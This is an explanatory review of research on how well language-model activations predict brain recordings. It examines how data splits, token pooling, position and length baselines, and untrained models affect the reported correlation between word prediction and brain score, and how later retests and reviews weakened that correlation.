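On Pereira2018 the ranking of the layers reversed. Early and late layers did best under shuffled splits, while intermediate layers did best under contiguous ones. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.60 using only the last token of each sentence, −0.86 using the mean of all tokens and −0.85 using the sum. On Blank2014 the correlation was also negative with the mean and the sum (−0.65 and −0.44), but positive with the last token (0.46). The rankings again agreed more on the ECoG data, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.61.

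Studies that used shuffled splits on these datasets reported either the best layer or the last one, so the layers they reported for Pereira2018 tended to be ones that do comparatively badly on new passages. The reversal also casts doubt on comparisons between models. If shuffling can favour one layer of GPT-2 XL over another, it can also favour one model over another for reasons that have little to do with language.

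### Holding out whole passages

Kauf and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2021 study, found the same problem while studying what GPT-2 XL and the brain have in common. They gave GPT-2 XL altered versions of the Pereira2018 sentences and used its activations to predict the brain's responses to the originals. With the unaltered sentences, the score was about 0.35 when they used a shuffled split and about 0.10 when they held out whole passages.

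They suggest three possible causes, which could all be at work:

- **Shared context.** GPT-2 XL received the earlier sentences of a passage along with each new one, so training and test activations had some of their input in common.
- **Autocorrelation in the fMRI signal.** This is the effect that OASM isolates.
- **New subject matter.** A regression that has never encountered a sentence about beekeeping may do badly on beekeeping even if the language model resembles the brain.

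To check the first cause, shared context, they gave GPT-2 XL each sentence without the rest of its passage. The shuffled score was then about 0.26. This is lower than 0.35, so shared context seems to help, but still far above 0.10. They tentatively concluded that shared context is not the main cause, and said that separating the other two may take new recordings of participants reading varied sentences in random order.

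Each topic in Pereira2018 has three or four passages, and Hadidi and colleagues' contiguous splits never held out more than one passage per topic at a time. When the clarinet passage was in the test set, for example, the passages about the accordion, the piano and the violin stayed in the training set. GPT-2 XL's score still fell, which suggests that unfamiliar topics don't fully explain the drop. But the split does not completely remove the third cause, because a passage about clarinets also contains things that no passage about pianos does.

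Other tests by Kauf and colleagues suggest that the score depends on which passage a sentence comes from. In one, they trained the regression on the original sentences, then tested it with each sentence's activations replaced by those of another sentence. Using a sentence from the same passage lowered the score only from 0.35 to 0.31, while using one from another passage on the same topic lowered it to 0.11. The 0.31 is somewhat inflated because about half the sentences kept their own activations. The test set often contained only one sentence from a passage, so there was nothing to swap it with. When they reran the test with larger test sets, this share fell to 17% and the pattern was the same.

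In the test that gave the clearest warning, the researchers replaced every word in the dataset with a random one, then trained and tested the regression on the resulting lists. GPT-2 XL received the earlier lists from the same passage as context. The score was unexpectedly high, even though the lists did not preserve the meaning of the sentences participants had read. List length alone did not explain this, because the score fell almost to chance when the researchers filled every list with copies of a single word. The high score from random words also disappeared when they held out whole passages. The random lists probably scored well because lists from the same passage share context, so their activations indicate which passage they belong to, much as OASM's features do.

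### How researchers combine the tokens

Researchers who use a contiguous split must still make other choices, including the pooling method. Schrimpf and colleagues kept only the last token of each sentence, which in Pereira2018 is always a full stop.

Using the full stop's vector to represent a sentence suits some models better than others. In a unidirectional model such as GPT-2, the full stop is the only token in the sentence whose vector can draw on all the words, so it works fairly well as a summary. In a bidirectional model such as BERT, every token's vector can draw on the whole sentence, and nothing in the training requires the full stop to summarise it. The method makes no sense for static embeddings, because the full stop has the same vector in every sentence.

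Hadidi and colleagues compared each unidirectional transformer with each bidirectional one on Pereira2018, using contiguous splits. With last-token pooling, the unidirectional model was significantly better in 51.1% of the comparisons. With mean pooling, sum pooling or whichever method suited each model best, it was significantly better in fewer than 10%. About 5% of comparisons would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if the two kinds of model were equally good. Most of the advantage for unidirectional models therefore came from the use of last-token pooling.

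This is relevant to the 2021 argument about prediction, which relied partly on the GPT-2 models' high scores. With contiguous splits and the best pooling method for each model, unidirectional transformers did not consistently beat bidirectional ones on any of the three datasets, nor did they consistently beat newer recurrent networks. Static embeddings still scored lower than all the contextual models.

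Last-token pooling also lowers scores in general. Binhuraib and colleagues tested it with a small GPT-2 on three sets of fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. It did worse on all three than averaging or summing the tokens heard during each scan, presumably because it discards all but the last token. Pooling matters much less for ECoG, because researchers have to combine tokens only when the model splits a word into pieces.

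### Position and sentence length

Summing the tokens also captures information about sentence length, because a sum over twenty tokens tends to be larger than a sum over ten. Signals of this kind carry over to new passages, so contiguous splits do not remove them.

Hadidi and colleagues built a second baseline, PWR, from position and word rate. For Pereira2018 it has five features. Four mark whether a sentence comes first, second, third or fourth in its passage, with some smoothing between neighbouring positions, and the fifth is the number of words in the sentence. Unlike OASM, PWR gives the third sentence of every passage the same position features, so a regression fitted on some passages can make predictions for new ones.

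PWR is similar for the other datasets. For Fedorenko2016, it marks each word's position and adds a signal that rises steadily through the sentence. For Blank2014, it includes signals that rise at the start of a story and then stay flat, plus the number of words in each 2-second stretch.

Under contiguous splits, PWR did about as well as static embeddings on Pereira2018, rivalled the contextual models on Fedorenko2016 and beat them on Blank2014. Adding GloVe to PWR improved the predictions for Pereira2018, and the combination accounted for over 85% of what GPT-2 XL explained in that dataset. PWR alone accounted for over 80% in Fedorenko2016 and nearly 100% in Blank2014. Adding GPT-2 XL to these baselines significantly improved the predictions in about 3.4% of voxels in Pereira2018, 4.7% of electrodes in Fedorenko2016 and none of the regions in Blank2014. RoBERTa-Large, RWKV and Llama gave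 similar results.

The figure for Pereira2018 is easy to misread, because GloVe contains a good deal of information about what words mean. Feghhi and colleagues show how much each ingredient contributes. They started with position and length and added more complex features one at a time, each time calculating the share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance that the baseline accounted for:

| Features in the baseline | 384-sentence experiment | 243-sentence experiment |
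|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + one fixed vector per word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + separate vectors for each sense of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + grammatical structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Position and length account for roughly half of what GPT-2 XL explains. Much of the rest comes from the meanings of individual words, which is part of language processing. Context adds little. Representing word senses (such as whether "mouse" means the animal or the computer device) or sentence structure contributed less than ten percentage points in either experiment. Since GPT-2 XL differs from GloVe in using context, a high score on Pereira2018 is poor evidence that GPT-2 XL and the brain process sentences in a similar way.

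Kauf and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion, that the match depends mainly on the meanings of content words. With a shuffled split, scrambling the order of the words lowered GPT-2 XL's score by between 8% and 24%. Keeping only the nouns lowered it by about 42%, and keeping only function words such as "in" and "every" lowered it by about 83%. Hadidi and colleagues are more cautious about this conclusion, because word meanings are hard to separate from position and length in these passages. PWR accounted for about 55% of what GloVe explained in Pereira2018.

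A baseline as simple as PWR can do well for more than one reason:

- **Position may stand in for language.** The study that first reported the ECoG data found that activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence. A rising signal predicts this activity well, but the activity may still reflect comprehension. In Pereira2018, many passages present their information in a similar order, so a sentence's position says something about its content.
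- **Some position effects may be artefacts.** Antonello and co-workers (2023) found a signal in the first 100 seconds of recorded stories that depended on position, and left those seconds out of their test data. Hadidi and colleagues found similar effects at the beginning of the Blank2014 stories.
- **Small baselines have an advantage in small datasets.** A regression can estimate five weights from a few hundred noisy sentences much more reliably than 1,600. GPT-2 XL's activations may contain information about the brain's responses that the regression cannot extract from so little data. The team used a form of ridge regression that gives each set of features its own penalty, which reduces this problem without removing it.

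The figure of nearly 100% for Blank2014 is hard to interpret because the formula divides by what the language model explains alone, which is very little here. Suppose the model alone explains 0.001 and the baseline alone explains 0.010. If the two together explain 0.0105, the baseline accounts for 50% of what the model explains, and if they explain 0.0100, it accounts for 100%. A difference of 0.0005, far smaller than the noise, doubles the result. In the preprint, GPT-2 XL did not predict any region in Blank2014 significantly better than the average response did. The percentage is therefore little help in judging what GPT-2 XL and PWR have in common. The more useful finding is that GPT-2 XL explained almost nothing in this dataset.

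GPT-2 XL still performed significantly better than PWR with GloVe on Pereira2018 with last-token or sum pooling. The baselines come close to a trained model's performance but don't fully match it.

### Why untrained models score above zero

The baselines explain practically all of an untrained model's brain score. Under contiguous splits, PWR did about as well as an untrained GPT-2 XL on all three datasets and accounted for over 98% of what the untrained model explained in each. Hadidi and colleagues found no voxel, electrode or region where the untrained model significantly improved on PWR.

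A network with random weights can carry these signals because of how it is built. Feghhi and colleagues trace the sentence-length signal to GELU, a function inside each layer that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes most negative ones towards zero. Inputs of −1 and 1 average zero, but GELU turns them into about −0.16 and 0.84, which average 0.34. Each token's vector therefore gets a slight positive shift. Shifts of 0.34 add up to 3.4 over ten tokens and 6.8 over twenty, so the sum grows with sentence length.

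Information about sentence position comes from the vectors GPT-2 adds to tokens according to their place in the text. In an untrained model these vectors are random, but they are the same for every passage. The second sentences of two passages occupy roughly the same places, so their summed activations are similar even when their words differ.

On this account, the architecture contributes a rough word count and a marker of position, rather than the gist of a passage, which is what Schrimpf and colleagues had suggested. Their control with random word vectors was unlikely to reveal this, because those vectors carry no information about where a word falls in the text.

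Other features of an untrained network can affect its score on other recordings. In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022), Pasquiou and co-workers used fMRI recordings of people listening to an audiobook. An untrained GloVe, which assigns each word a random vector, predicted the recordings better than untrained transformers did. They suggest that the regression learns the typical brain response to words that appear in both the training and the test data, such as "the". A random vector is enough for that because it identifies the word. Size may help too. In *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025), larger untrained models predicted the Pereira2018 responses better than smaller ones.

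One way to deal with all this is to subtract the untrained score. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 small GPT-2 models, five on simple English stories and the other twenty on computer code in four forms, from Python to machine code. All had the same design, and Parra compared them with three untrained copies, using splits that kept passages on one topic, sentences or stories together. The scores are raw correlations averaged over all the layers:

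| | Untrained | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 (243 sentences) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

On the Pereira2018 sentences, untrained models, which have random weights, scored about half as high as models trained on English. Models trained on code scored barely higher than the untrained ones, so their above-zero score is little evidence that code and language have something in common in the brain. The English-trained models clearly outscored the code-trained ones. Every English-trained model also outscored every untrained model, but this advantage is less certain because there were only three untrained models.

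The ECoG data have the highest scores in the table, but training on English did not detectably raise them. Parra argues that researchers should report how much higher a trained model scores than an untrained copy, because the score can be high even when that difference is zero.

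## Does the correlation survive on the original models and datasets?

The correlation between word prediction and brain score disappears among contextual models when researchers hold out whole passages, sentences or stories for testing. Hadidi and colleagues found this in 2026 using most of the original models, the same brain recordings and the original perplexity values. Idan Blank, who worked on the 2026 paper, also co-wrote the 2021 study and was first author of the experiment that produced the Blank2014 recordings.

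In the retest, these three datasets do not support the 2021 claim. Word prediction and brain scores may still be related in general, because the datasets are small and the test could easily miss a modest correlation.

### What the team tested

Hadidi and colleagues used 36 of the 43 models: 28 bidirectional transformers, 6 unidirectional transformers, and the static embeddings GloVe and word2vec. They calculated new brain scores for each model with last-token, mean and sum pooling, and made a fourth set by taking the best method for each model. Three datasets and four sets of scores give 12 tests of the correlation.

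The team reused the perplexity values that Schrimpf and colleagues had published with their code, so any change in the correlation had to come from the brain scores or from the choice of models. The team also scored eight newer models from the Llama and RWKV families, but left them out of this test because the 2021 study has no perplexities for them.

| Split | Models | Significant correlations |
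|---|---|---|
| Contiguous | All 36 | every test |
| Contiguous | 34 contextual models | 0 of 12 |
| Shuffled | 34 contextual models | 6 of 12 |

Static embeddings have no last-token scores, so the tests of all 36 models cover only the other three sets of scores.

Two choices in the statistical tests made it easier to find support for the 2021 claim. The tests were one-sided, meaning they looked only for a positive correlation, and the team did not tighten the significance threshold to account for running 12 of them. Even so, none of the 12 tests on contextual models was significant with contiguous splits, and only half were with shuffled splits.

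The retest does not explain why shuffling favours models that predict words better. These models may make more use of the earlier text, so that their activations carry more information about which passage a sentence comes from. With a shuffled split, that information raises a model's score whether or not the brain uses anything like it.

### How two models can produce a correlation

A Pearson correlation depends on squared distances from the average, so a few extreme points can outweigh all the others. That is why adding two models to 34 could turn no correlation into a significant one.

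Imagine 34 models whose word prediction (x) and brain scores (y) are unrelated. Put both measures on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with higher numbers meaning better performance. Then Σx² = 34, Σy² = 34 and Σxy = 0. Now add two models that lie 4 standard deviations below average on both measures. Each adds 16 to all three sums, so Σx² and Σy² rise to 66 and Σxy rises to 32. The averages also shift to −8/36, or −0.22, which takes about 1.8 off each sum:

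r = (32 − 1.8) / (66 − 1.8) = 30.2 / 64.2 ≈ 0.47

With 36 models, a correlation of 0.47 has a one-sided p-value of about 0.002, although there is no correlation among 34 of them. If the two extra models were only 3 standard deviations below average, the correlation would fall to 0.33 and still be significant, but at 2 standard deviations it would be 0.18 and no longer significant. These distances are made up, so the closeness of 0.47 to the 2021 figure of 0.44 is a coincidence.

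GloVe and word2vec are extreme on both measures. Their perplexity is poor because a readout on top of a static embedding can only guess the next word from the current one. The vectors also contain nothing about the earlier text or the word's position, which lowers the brain score.

Hadidi and colleagues found a real gap between static and contextual models in all three datasets, but this is only a difference between two groups. If brain scores rise steadily as word prediction improves, as claimed in 2021, the rise should also be visible among the contextual models.

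### Tests within each class of model

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the relationship also held within each class of model, and argued that this ruled out differences between classes as the explanation. Only the transformer class had enough models to test this. The retest's 34 contextual models are all transformers from the original set, and they showed no significant correlation, which directly contradicts the 2021 claim.

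The team then tested bidirectional and unidirectional transformers separately, in case mixing them had hidden a relationship. The 28 bidirectional models showed no significant correlation on any dataset with any pooling method. The 6 unidirectional models showed a significant correlation only on Pereira2018 with last-token pooling (p = 0.022).

That single result is weak evidence because three datasets and three pooling methods make at least nine tests for the unidirectional models. If the tests were independent and no relationship existed, the chance of at least one passing the 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

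The lack of other significant results among the unidirectional models is just as uninformative. With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.73 to be significant, and the one that was significant must have been about 0.82. If the true correlation were 0.44, a test on six models would detect it only about a fifth of the time. The result for the bidirectional models is more informative, because with 28 models a correlation has to reach only about 0.32 to be significant.

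### The datasets no longer agree on which models are best

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues gave a second argument that their brain scores reflected something general about the models. Models that scored well on one dataset tended to score well on the others, which the researchers took to rule out quirks of any single dataset as the explanation.

Hadidi and colleagues repeated this comparison with 44 models, including the newer ones. With contiguous splits and the best pooling method for each model, the datasets agreed only when the two static embeddings were included. Among the 42 contextual models, no two datasets agreed significantly. When the team used the same pooling method for every model, the only significant comparison of the nine was between Pereira2018 and Blank2014, with mean pooling. With shuffled splits, every comparison was significant, with or without the static embeddings.

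Agreement between datasets does not rule out an artefact that is present in all of them. The 2021 study shuffled all three datasets, so a model whose activations are similar for neighbouring stretches of text would score higher on each one.

The datasets may disagree under contiguous splits because different model properties improve the fit to each one, since participants read passages in one, read single sentences in another and listened to stories in the third. Or the differences between contextual models may be so small that their order is due to noise. If so, these recordings cannot rank contextual models reliably, and a correlation between that ranking and anything else would be hard to find.

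### How closely the retest follows the original

Hadidi and colleagues left out seven models:

| Model | Why the team left it out |
|---|---|
| Transfo-XL-WT103, XLM-CLM-EnFr-1024, CTRL | The 2021 study had wrongly labelled these unidirectional models as bidirectional. The team replaced them with Llama models. |
| LSTM-LM1B, Skip-Thoughts | The team replaced these older recurrent networks with RWKV models, which are closer to transformers in size and ability. |
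| T5-11b | It needed too much memory. |
| ETM | This static embedding had learned from 10,000 to 100,000 times less text than GloVe or word2vec. |

The reason for leaving out the first three models is not very convincing for this test. These models already had perplexities, so the team could have corrected the labels and kept them, leaving nine unidirectional models instead of six. Dropping the two recurrent networks may also have mattered. Recurrent networks generally had lower brain scores than transformers in 2021. If these two also predicted words poorly, they would have strengthened the correlation among contextual models, though as another pair of outliers.

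The method also changed in several ways:

| | 2021 study | 2026 retest |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | ordinary least squares | ridge |
| Rounds of training and testing | 5 for each dataset | 8 and 6 for the two Pereira2018 experiments, 13 for Fedorenko2016, 8 for Blank2014 |
| Pooling | last token | last token, mean, sum and the best of these |
| Context for a Pereira2018 sentence | other passages on the topic as well | earlier sentences of the same passage |
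| Averaging over voxels and people | medians | means |
| Main test of the correlation | average of the three datasets | each dataset separately |

Most of these changes are improvements, and they are unlikely to explain why the correlation disappeared. The team used the same models, regression, pooling and number of rounds for the shuffled and contiguous analyses, so only the type of split differs between the analysis with 6 significant results and the one with none. More rounds also leave slightly more data for training. In the larger Pereira2018 experiment, each round trains on 336 of the 384 sentences, compared with about 307 in 2021.

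Still, the comparison of 6 against 0 counts how many correlations passed a threshold. With 34 models, a correlation of 0.30 passes and one of 0.28 does not, though they are practically the same. A direct test of whether the shuffled correlations are larger than the contiguous ones would be more convincing.

The paper does not start with a reproduction of the 0.44 figure and change one thing at a time from there. The team used ordinary least squares only to compare GPT-2 XL with the timing baseline OASM. In that comparison, with a shuffled split and last-token pooling, GPT-2 XL's scores were close to the 2021 scores before division by the noise ceiling.

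According to the 2021 paper, GPT-2 XL's middle-to-late layers predicted Pereira2018 best. But in a footnote to their 2024 preprint, Feghhi and colleagues point out that early and late layers do best in the scores released with the 2021 code. Their own shuffled analysis matched the released scores, and they did not know why the published figure differs.

The two papers also describe the perplexity calculation differently. Schrimpf and colleagues wrote that they fed the models tokens one after another rather than in chunks, while Hadidi and colleagues describe blocks of 32 tokens. If the second description is right, the models predicted each token from at most 31 earlier ones, so the perplexities are weak evidence of how well they use a long context. This would affect both studies, which rely on the same values.

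### Testing each dataset separately

The last row of the table matters most for the comparison with 2021. The 0.44 figure comes from averaging each model's brain scores over the three datasets, and the main text of the retest has no test that uses these averages.

Averaging can bring out a relationship that is too weak to detect in any one dataset, because the noise in the three sets of scores partly cancels out. If the scores vary equally in all three datasets, the correlation between word prediction and the average score is:

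r(average) = 3r / √(3 + 6ρ)

Here r is the correlation within each dataset and ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two datasets. Suppose r = 0.25 and the datasets' scores are related only through word prediction, so that ρ = 0.25², or about 0.06. The average of the scores then has a correlation of about 0.41 with word prediction. With 34 models, a correlation of 0.41 is significant but 0.25 is not.

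In this example, the best models would also seem to differ between datasets, because a correlation of 0.06 is far too small to detect. The retest results are therefore compatible with either a weak relationship in all three datasets or no relationship in any of them. The team has released the data behind its figures, and repeating the test on the averages would help to decide between the two.

Testing the datasets separately is still a fair check on part of the 2021 result, because Schrimpf and colleagues also reported significant correlations for Pereira2018 and Blank2014 individually. With contiguous splits, neither correlation holds up among contextual models.

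### How large a correlation could the retest have missed?

A non-significant result means little if the test was unlikely to detect the effect. With 34 models and a one-sided test at the 5% level, a correlation must reach about 0.29 to be significant. Fisher's transformation, which gave the margin of error for the 2021 correlation, also gives the chance of reaching that threshold.

For a true correlation of 0.3, the transformed value is 0.310 and the threshold becomes 0.295. The standard error is 1/√31, or 0.180, so the true value is 0.08 standard errors above the threshold and the test would detect the correlation about 53% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other values. Its last column gives the chance that the test would miss the correlation in all three datasets, if their errors are independent.

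| True correlation | Chance of detecting it in one dataset | Chance that all three miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 10% |
| 0.44 | 84% | 0.4% |

The retest provides strong evidence against a correlation as large as 0.44 in every dataset, moderate evidence against 0.3, and hardly any against 0.2. Many of the 34 models are different sizes of the same design, so the real margin of error is wider and the evidence somewhat weaker than the table suggests.

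These figures are correlations with the measured brain scores, which contain noise. Noise shrinks a correlation by multiplying it by the square root of the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation between models that isn't noise. If half of that variation were noise, an underlying correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.35. Noise in the perplexities would shrink it further.

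The retest may also put large models at a disadvantage. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that a regression on a large model's activations can overfit when the data are few and noisy, even with ridge regression. Larger models usually predict words better, so overfitting would lower the scores of the best word predictors and could hide a positive correlation. Choosing the best layer on the test data favors larger models, because they tend to have more layers to choose from. The team found that choosing the layer on separate data made almost no difference, so this advantage is probably small. The size of the overfitting effect is unknown.

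### Nastase's review

In June 2025, the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase published *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues*, a detailed review of a preprint of the retest, then called *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. Nastase called the paper "unequivocally correct" about certain mistakes in earlier work, and agreed that the correlation effectively disappears in these datasets when the data are split properly. Nastase's objections were mostly about how far readers would generalise the result.

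Nastase feared that people who already doubted the approach would use the paper to dismiss the approach altogether, and asked the team to specify which studies had used shuffled splits. A quick check of papers from several laboratories suggested that most had held out unbroken stretches of data. Nastase cautioned that the selection was biased towards familiar work, but the wider survey in the published paper reached the same conclusion.

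Nastase objected that the recordings came from small samples and that the datasets were "oddball" compared with the long stories many laboratories now use. Isolated sentences and short encyclopedia-style passages may not engage people much, and they may reveal little of what language models gain from context. Nastase pointed to larger studies that had found the correlation, and argued that failing to find it in these datasets does not mean it would be absent in others.

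The choice of voxels could matter as well. The localizer selects voxels that respond more to sentences than to nonwords. A voxel that responded equally strongly to every sentence would pass this test, but its responses would not vary between sentences, so a language model would have no differences to predict. Voxels with more informative responses may lie outside the selected areas. Nastase did not know whether the selected voxels are unusually easy for simple baselines to predict, but thought it possible and noted that the team had tested no others.

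This objection applies equally to the 2021 study, which used the same voxels. It limits what we can conclude from the retest about the rest of the brain, but it is not a reason to accept the original finding despite the retest.

Nastase also raised several technical problems:

- **Leakage between training and test data.** The team had rescaled the models' activations using the average and spread of the whole dataset, so the training data contained a little information about the test data.
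- **Negative scores.** They had replaced negative R² values with zero for each voxel separately, which can hide how many voxels a model fails to predict.
- **Slow drifts in the signal.** If earlier processing had not removed gradual changes in the fMRI signal, these would help a baseline built from timing.
- **The delay of the blood response.** The analysis of Blank2014 assumed a fixed delay of 4 seconds instead of letting the regression fit it.

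### What the published version changed

The version published in April 2026 is more cautious than the preprint. In the preprint's title, illusions of alignment "emerge" from fragile methods, while in the published title, spurious alignment "can emerge" from non-robust ones. The preprint's abstract attributed interesting connections between models and brains on the three datasets largely to poor methods and confounds. In the published abstract, the team wrote that many studies avoid these problems and that "some apparent alignment" is due to them. The journal's reviewers also commented on the paper, so Nastase may not be responsible for every change.

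In the discussion, Hadidi and colleagues now limit their conclusions to the three datasets. They say their result does not imply a failure across the field, and they describe the evidence from other recordings as mixed but leaning positive. They list the small datasets and the restricted choice of voxels among the study's limitations, and acknowledge that simple baselines may have an advantage in the voxels they used. They also cite research showing that responses in the language network do vary reliably from sentence to sentence, which partly answers Nastase's concern.

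The technical points also led to changes. The published analysis rescales the activations using only the training data. It replaces negative values with zero only after averaging over each participant's voxels, so a badly predicted voxel now lowers the average. A supplementary analysis of Blank2014 also combines model activations from four successive scans, which gives the regression some freedom to fit the delay.

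A new section describes how the recordings were processed before the 2021 study used them. For Pereira2018, the scanner ran continuously, and a separate regression estimated one response per sentence. Nastase had been puzzled by an incorrect statement that the scanner took a single image after each sentence. Filtering had removed the slowest drifts, but changes lasting about as long as a passage could remain in the data. The Pereira2018 filter removed changes with a cycle longer than 200 seconds, and a four-sentence passage takes about 36 seconds.

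The Blank2014 filter also removed fast changes, keeping only cycles of roughly 11 to 125 seconds. Two measurements taken 2 seconds apart will therefore be similar whatever the participant was hearing, which makes a shuffled split especially unsuitable for these recordings.

The team limited its claim to the original datasets and did not repeat the analysis on other voxels or on larger datasets. Nastase had said that a general claim would need those tests, but that the narrower claim would be fine if the team was explicit about it.

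### Later work by the 2021 authors

Martin Schrimpf and Greta Tuckute, who both worked on the 2021 study, used stricter splits in a later comparison of models and brains, *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025). *From Language to Cognition* cites the 2024 preprint by Feghhi and colleagues when explaining how the data were divided. All the passages on a topic are held out together, which is stricter than the retest's splits. On Pereira2018, this halved the raw scores of trained models.

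They also conclude that current models leave much of the predictable brain response unexplained, even on the best available recordings. In 2021, GPT-2 XL had seemed to reach almost 100% of the noise ceiling on two of the three datasets.

AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the higher scores under shuffled splits to the context that sentences on the same topic share, while Feghhi and colleagues emphasise autocorrelation in the brain signal. The two groups also disagree about untrained models, which still scored about half as high as trained ones when whole topics were held out. AlKhamissi and colleagues take this as a sign that combining information across words makes a network more brain-like. Part of their evidence is that untrained transformers did better with a fixed vector added for each position in the text, but that also fits the simpler explanation that the scores come from position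 itself.

AlKhamissi and colleagues followed eight models from a single family, Pythia, through training, which tests whether a model's brain score rises as it learns to predict words. They did not recalculate the correlation across the 43 original models.

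## Does the correlation appear in other brain recordings?

Two studies from 2022 tested the correlation on larger sets of recordings and seem to disagree. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King) found a strong correlation between word prediction and brain score in about 100 readers. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (Pasquiou and co-workers) found that perplexity predicted brain score poorly in 51 people listening to an audiobook. Both teams trained their own models and held out continuous stretches of data, so shuffled splits don't explain the difference.

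### Thousands of networks from one basic design

Caucheteux and King used recordings of 102 Dutch speakers who each read 120 of 400 isolated sentences, one word at a time. The sentences were 9 to 15 words long. Each person spent about an hour in an fMRI scanner and another hour in a magnetoencephalography (MEG) machine. MEG uses sensors around the head to measure the weak magnetic fields that active nerve cells produce. It can follow the response to each word and needs no surgery, but locates activity less precisely than ECoG. The analysis covers 100 people for fMRI and 95 for MEG.

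Schrimpf and colleagues had considered it too expensive to train many models from scratch, but Caucheteux and King did so with small transformers. They trained 36 models, one for each combination of three depths (4, 8 or 12 layers), three widths (128, 256 or 512 activations per token), two numbers of attention heads (the parts of a layer that draw information from other tokens) and two training tasks (predicting the next word or filling in masked words). All 36 learned from the same 278 million words of Dutch Wikipedia, with the same vocabulary of about 50,000 words.

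The researchers saved each model at about 100 stages of training, starting with its random initial weights. This gave them roughly 3,600 networks, or 32,400 sets of activations counting each layer separately. They tested word prediction on 181,000 words of Wikipedia that the models had not seen, and scored it by top-1 accuracy, the share of words for which the model's most probable guess is correct. Unlike perplexity, top-1 accuracy does not depend on how much probability a model gives the right word when its first guess is wrong.

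To calculate brain scores, they fitted ridge regressions and never divided a block of five consecutive sentences between training and test data. The correlation between accuracy and brain score was positive everywhere and strongest in the middle layers:

| Layers | fMRI | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Input | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Output | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The brain scores are very small. Untrained networks averaged 0.019 for fMRI and 0.018 for MEG, and the next-word models peaked at 0.056 and 0.039. These scores are averaged over the whole brain, including areas that hardly respond to language, and come from recordings of single readings. The noise ceilings were 0.060 for fMRI and 0.020 for MEG. One trained model's middle layer scored 0.041 on MEG, about twice the ceiling. No score can exceed a true ceiling in the long run, so the MEG ceiling is almost certainly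 an underestimate.

### What the strong correlation measures

The 2021 study compared finished models, whereas Caucheteux and King's networks differ in accuracy mostly because of how long each had trained. The researchers spaced the saved stages logarithmically, so many come from early in training. A correlation across such a wide range can be high even if, among finished models, those that predict words better don't match brain responses any better.

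Suppose half the networks have barely trained, with an accuracy of 5% and an average brain score of 0.020, while the other half have finished, with an accuracy of 40% and an average score of 0.045. Within each half, the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.005 for reasons unrelated to word prediction. Each half's average lies 0.0125 from the overall average, so the correlation is:

r = 0.0125 / √(0.0125² + 0.005²) ≈ 0.93

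The invented numbers give a correlation of 0.93, although accuracy tells us nothing about which finished model has the higher brain score.

In the real data, next-word models' fMRI scores peaked at a prediction accuracy of 32% and their MEG scores at 43%. The most accurate models, at 46%, had significantly lower brain scores than these peaks. Caucheteux and King speculate that the models were overfitting an objective that only partly matches what the brain does. These models are small, so the decline began well below the prediction accuracy that GPT-2 XL and its successors reach.

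The researchers also tried to separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of a network's other properties. They trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict brain scores from accuracy, depth, width, number of attention heads, training task, amount of training and layer position. They then scrambled one property at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. Scrambling accuracy lowered the correlation between predicted and actual brain scores the most, by 0.56 for fMRI and 0.51 for MEG.

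This is better evidence than the simple correlation, because accuracy mattered more than the amount of training. But accuracy depends on the network's design, task and amount of training, so it summarises several of the other properties. A random forest will therefore tend to rely on it whether or not word prediction makes a network match the brain.

The number of networks also makes the result look more certain than it is. Two successive stages of one model are nearly the same network, and all 36 models are variants of one basic design. The paper's margins of error, such as 0.77 ± 0.01, measure how much the correlation varies between participants, not how much it would vary with other models.

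Word position may contribute to the scores here too. The language models predicted activity in the early visual cortex, and Caucheteux and King attribute this to information in the activations about where a word falls in its sentence. The untrained networks probably carry some of the same information, so position is unlikely to explain the whole rise in scores during training. Fitting a baseline like PWR to the same recordings would help to measure how much position contributes.

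### Models with different designs

Pasquiou and co-workers wanted to compare designs without the uneven training data and vocabularies of the 2021 study. They trained GloVe, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), GPT-2 and BERT on the same collections of text, with the same 50,001-token vocabulary. The collections ranged from 240 megabytes of books to 4.8 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. The researchers gave the contextual models only one, two or four layers to save computing time. The training was not perfectly matched, because GloVe and the LSTMs went through the text 23 times and the transformers only 5.

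The 51 participants listened to all of *The Little Prince* in nine fMRI runs of about 10 minutes each. In each round of the analysis, Pasquiou and colleagues trained the regression on seven runs, chose the ridge penalty on an eighth and tested it on the ninth. A model's brain score was the average correlation in the quarter of voxels that responded most consistently across participants.

They measured word prediction by perplexity on a separate set of books and found no clear relationship between perplexity and brain score across all the contextual models. On average, the LSTMs had worse perplexities than the GPT-2 models but higher brain scores. This comparison includes GPT-2 models from partway through training, not just finished ones.

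Within each design, adding layers improved both perplexity and brain score. Going from one layer to four raised the brain score by 0.02 for GPT-2, 0.01 for BERT and 0.004 for the LSTM. The regression used the activations of all the layers, so deeper models also gave it more features. Extra features alone probably don't explain the gain, because adding layers to the untrained models left their scores unchanged or lowered them.

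The pattern was less clear in other comparisons. As GPT-2 and the LSTM trained, their brain scores did not always rise when perplexity improved. LSTMs trained on different amounts of text also showed no simple relationship between perplexity and brain scores. The paper gives no correlation coefficient for any of these comparisons. Its conclusion that perplexity is a poor predictor is based on looking at the plots, so we can't tell whether the true correlation is zero or only weak.

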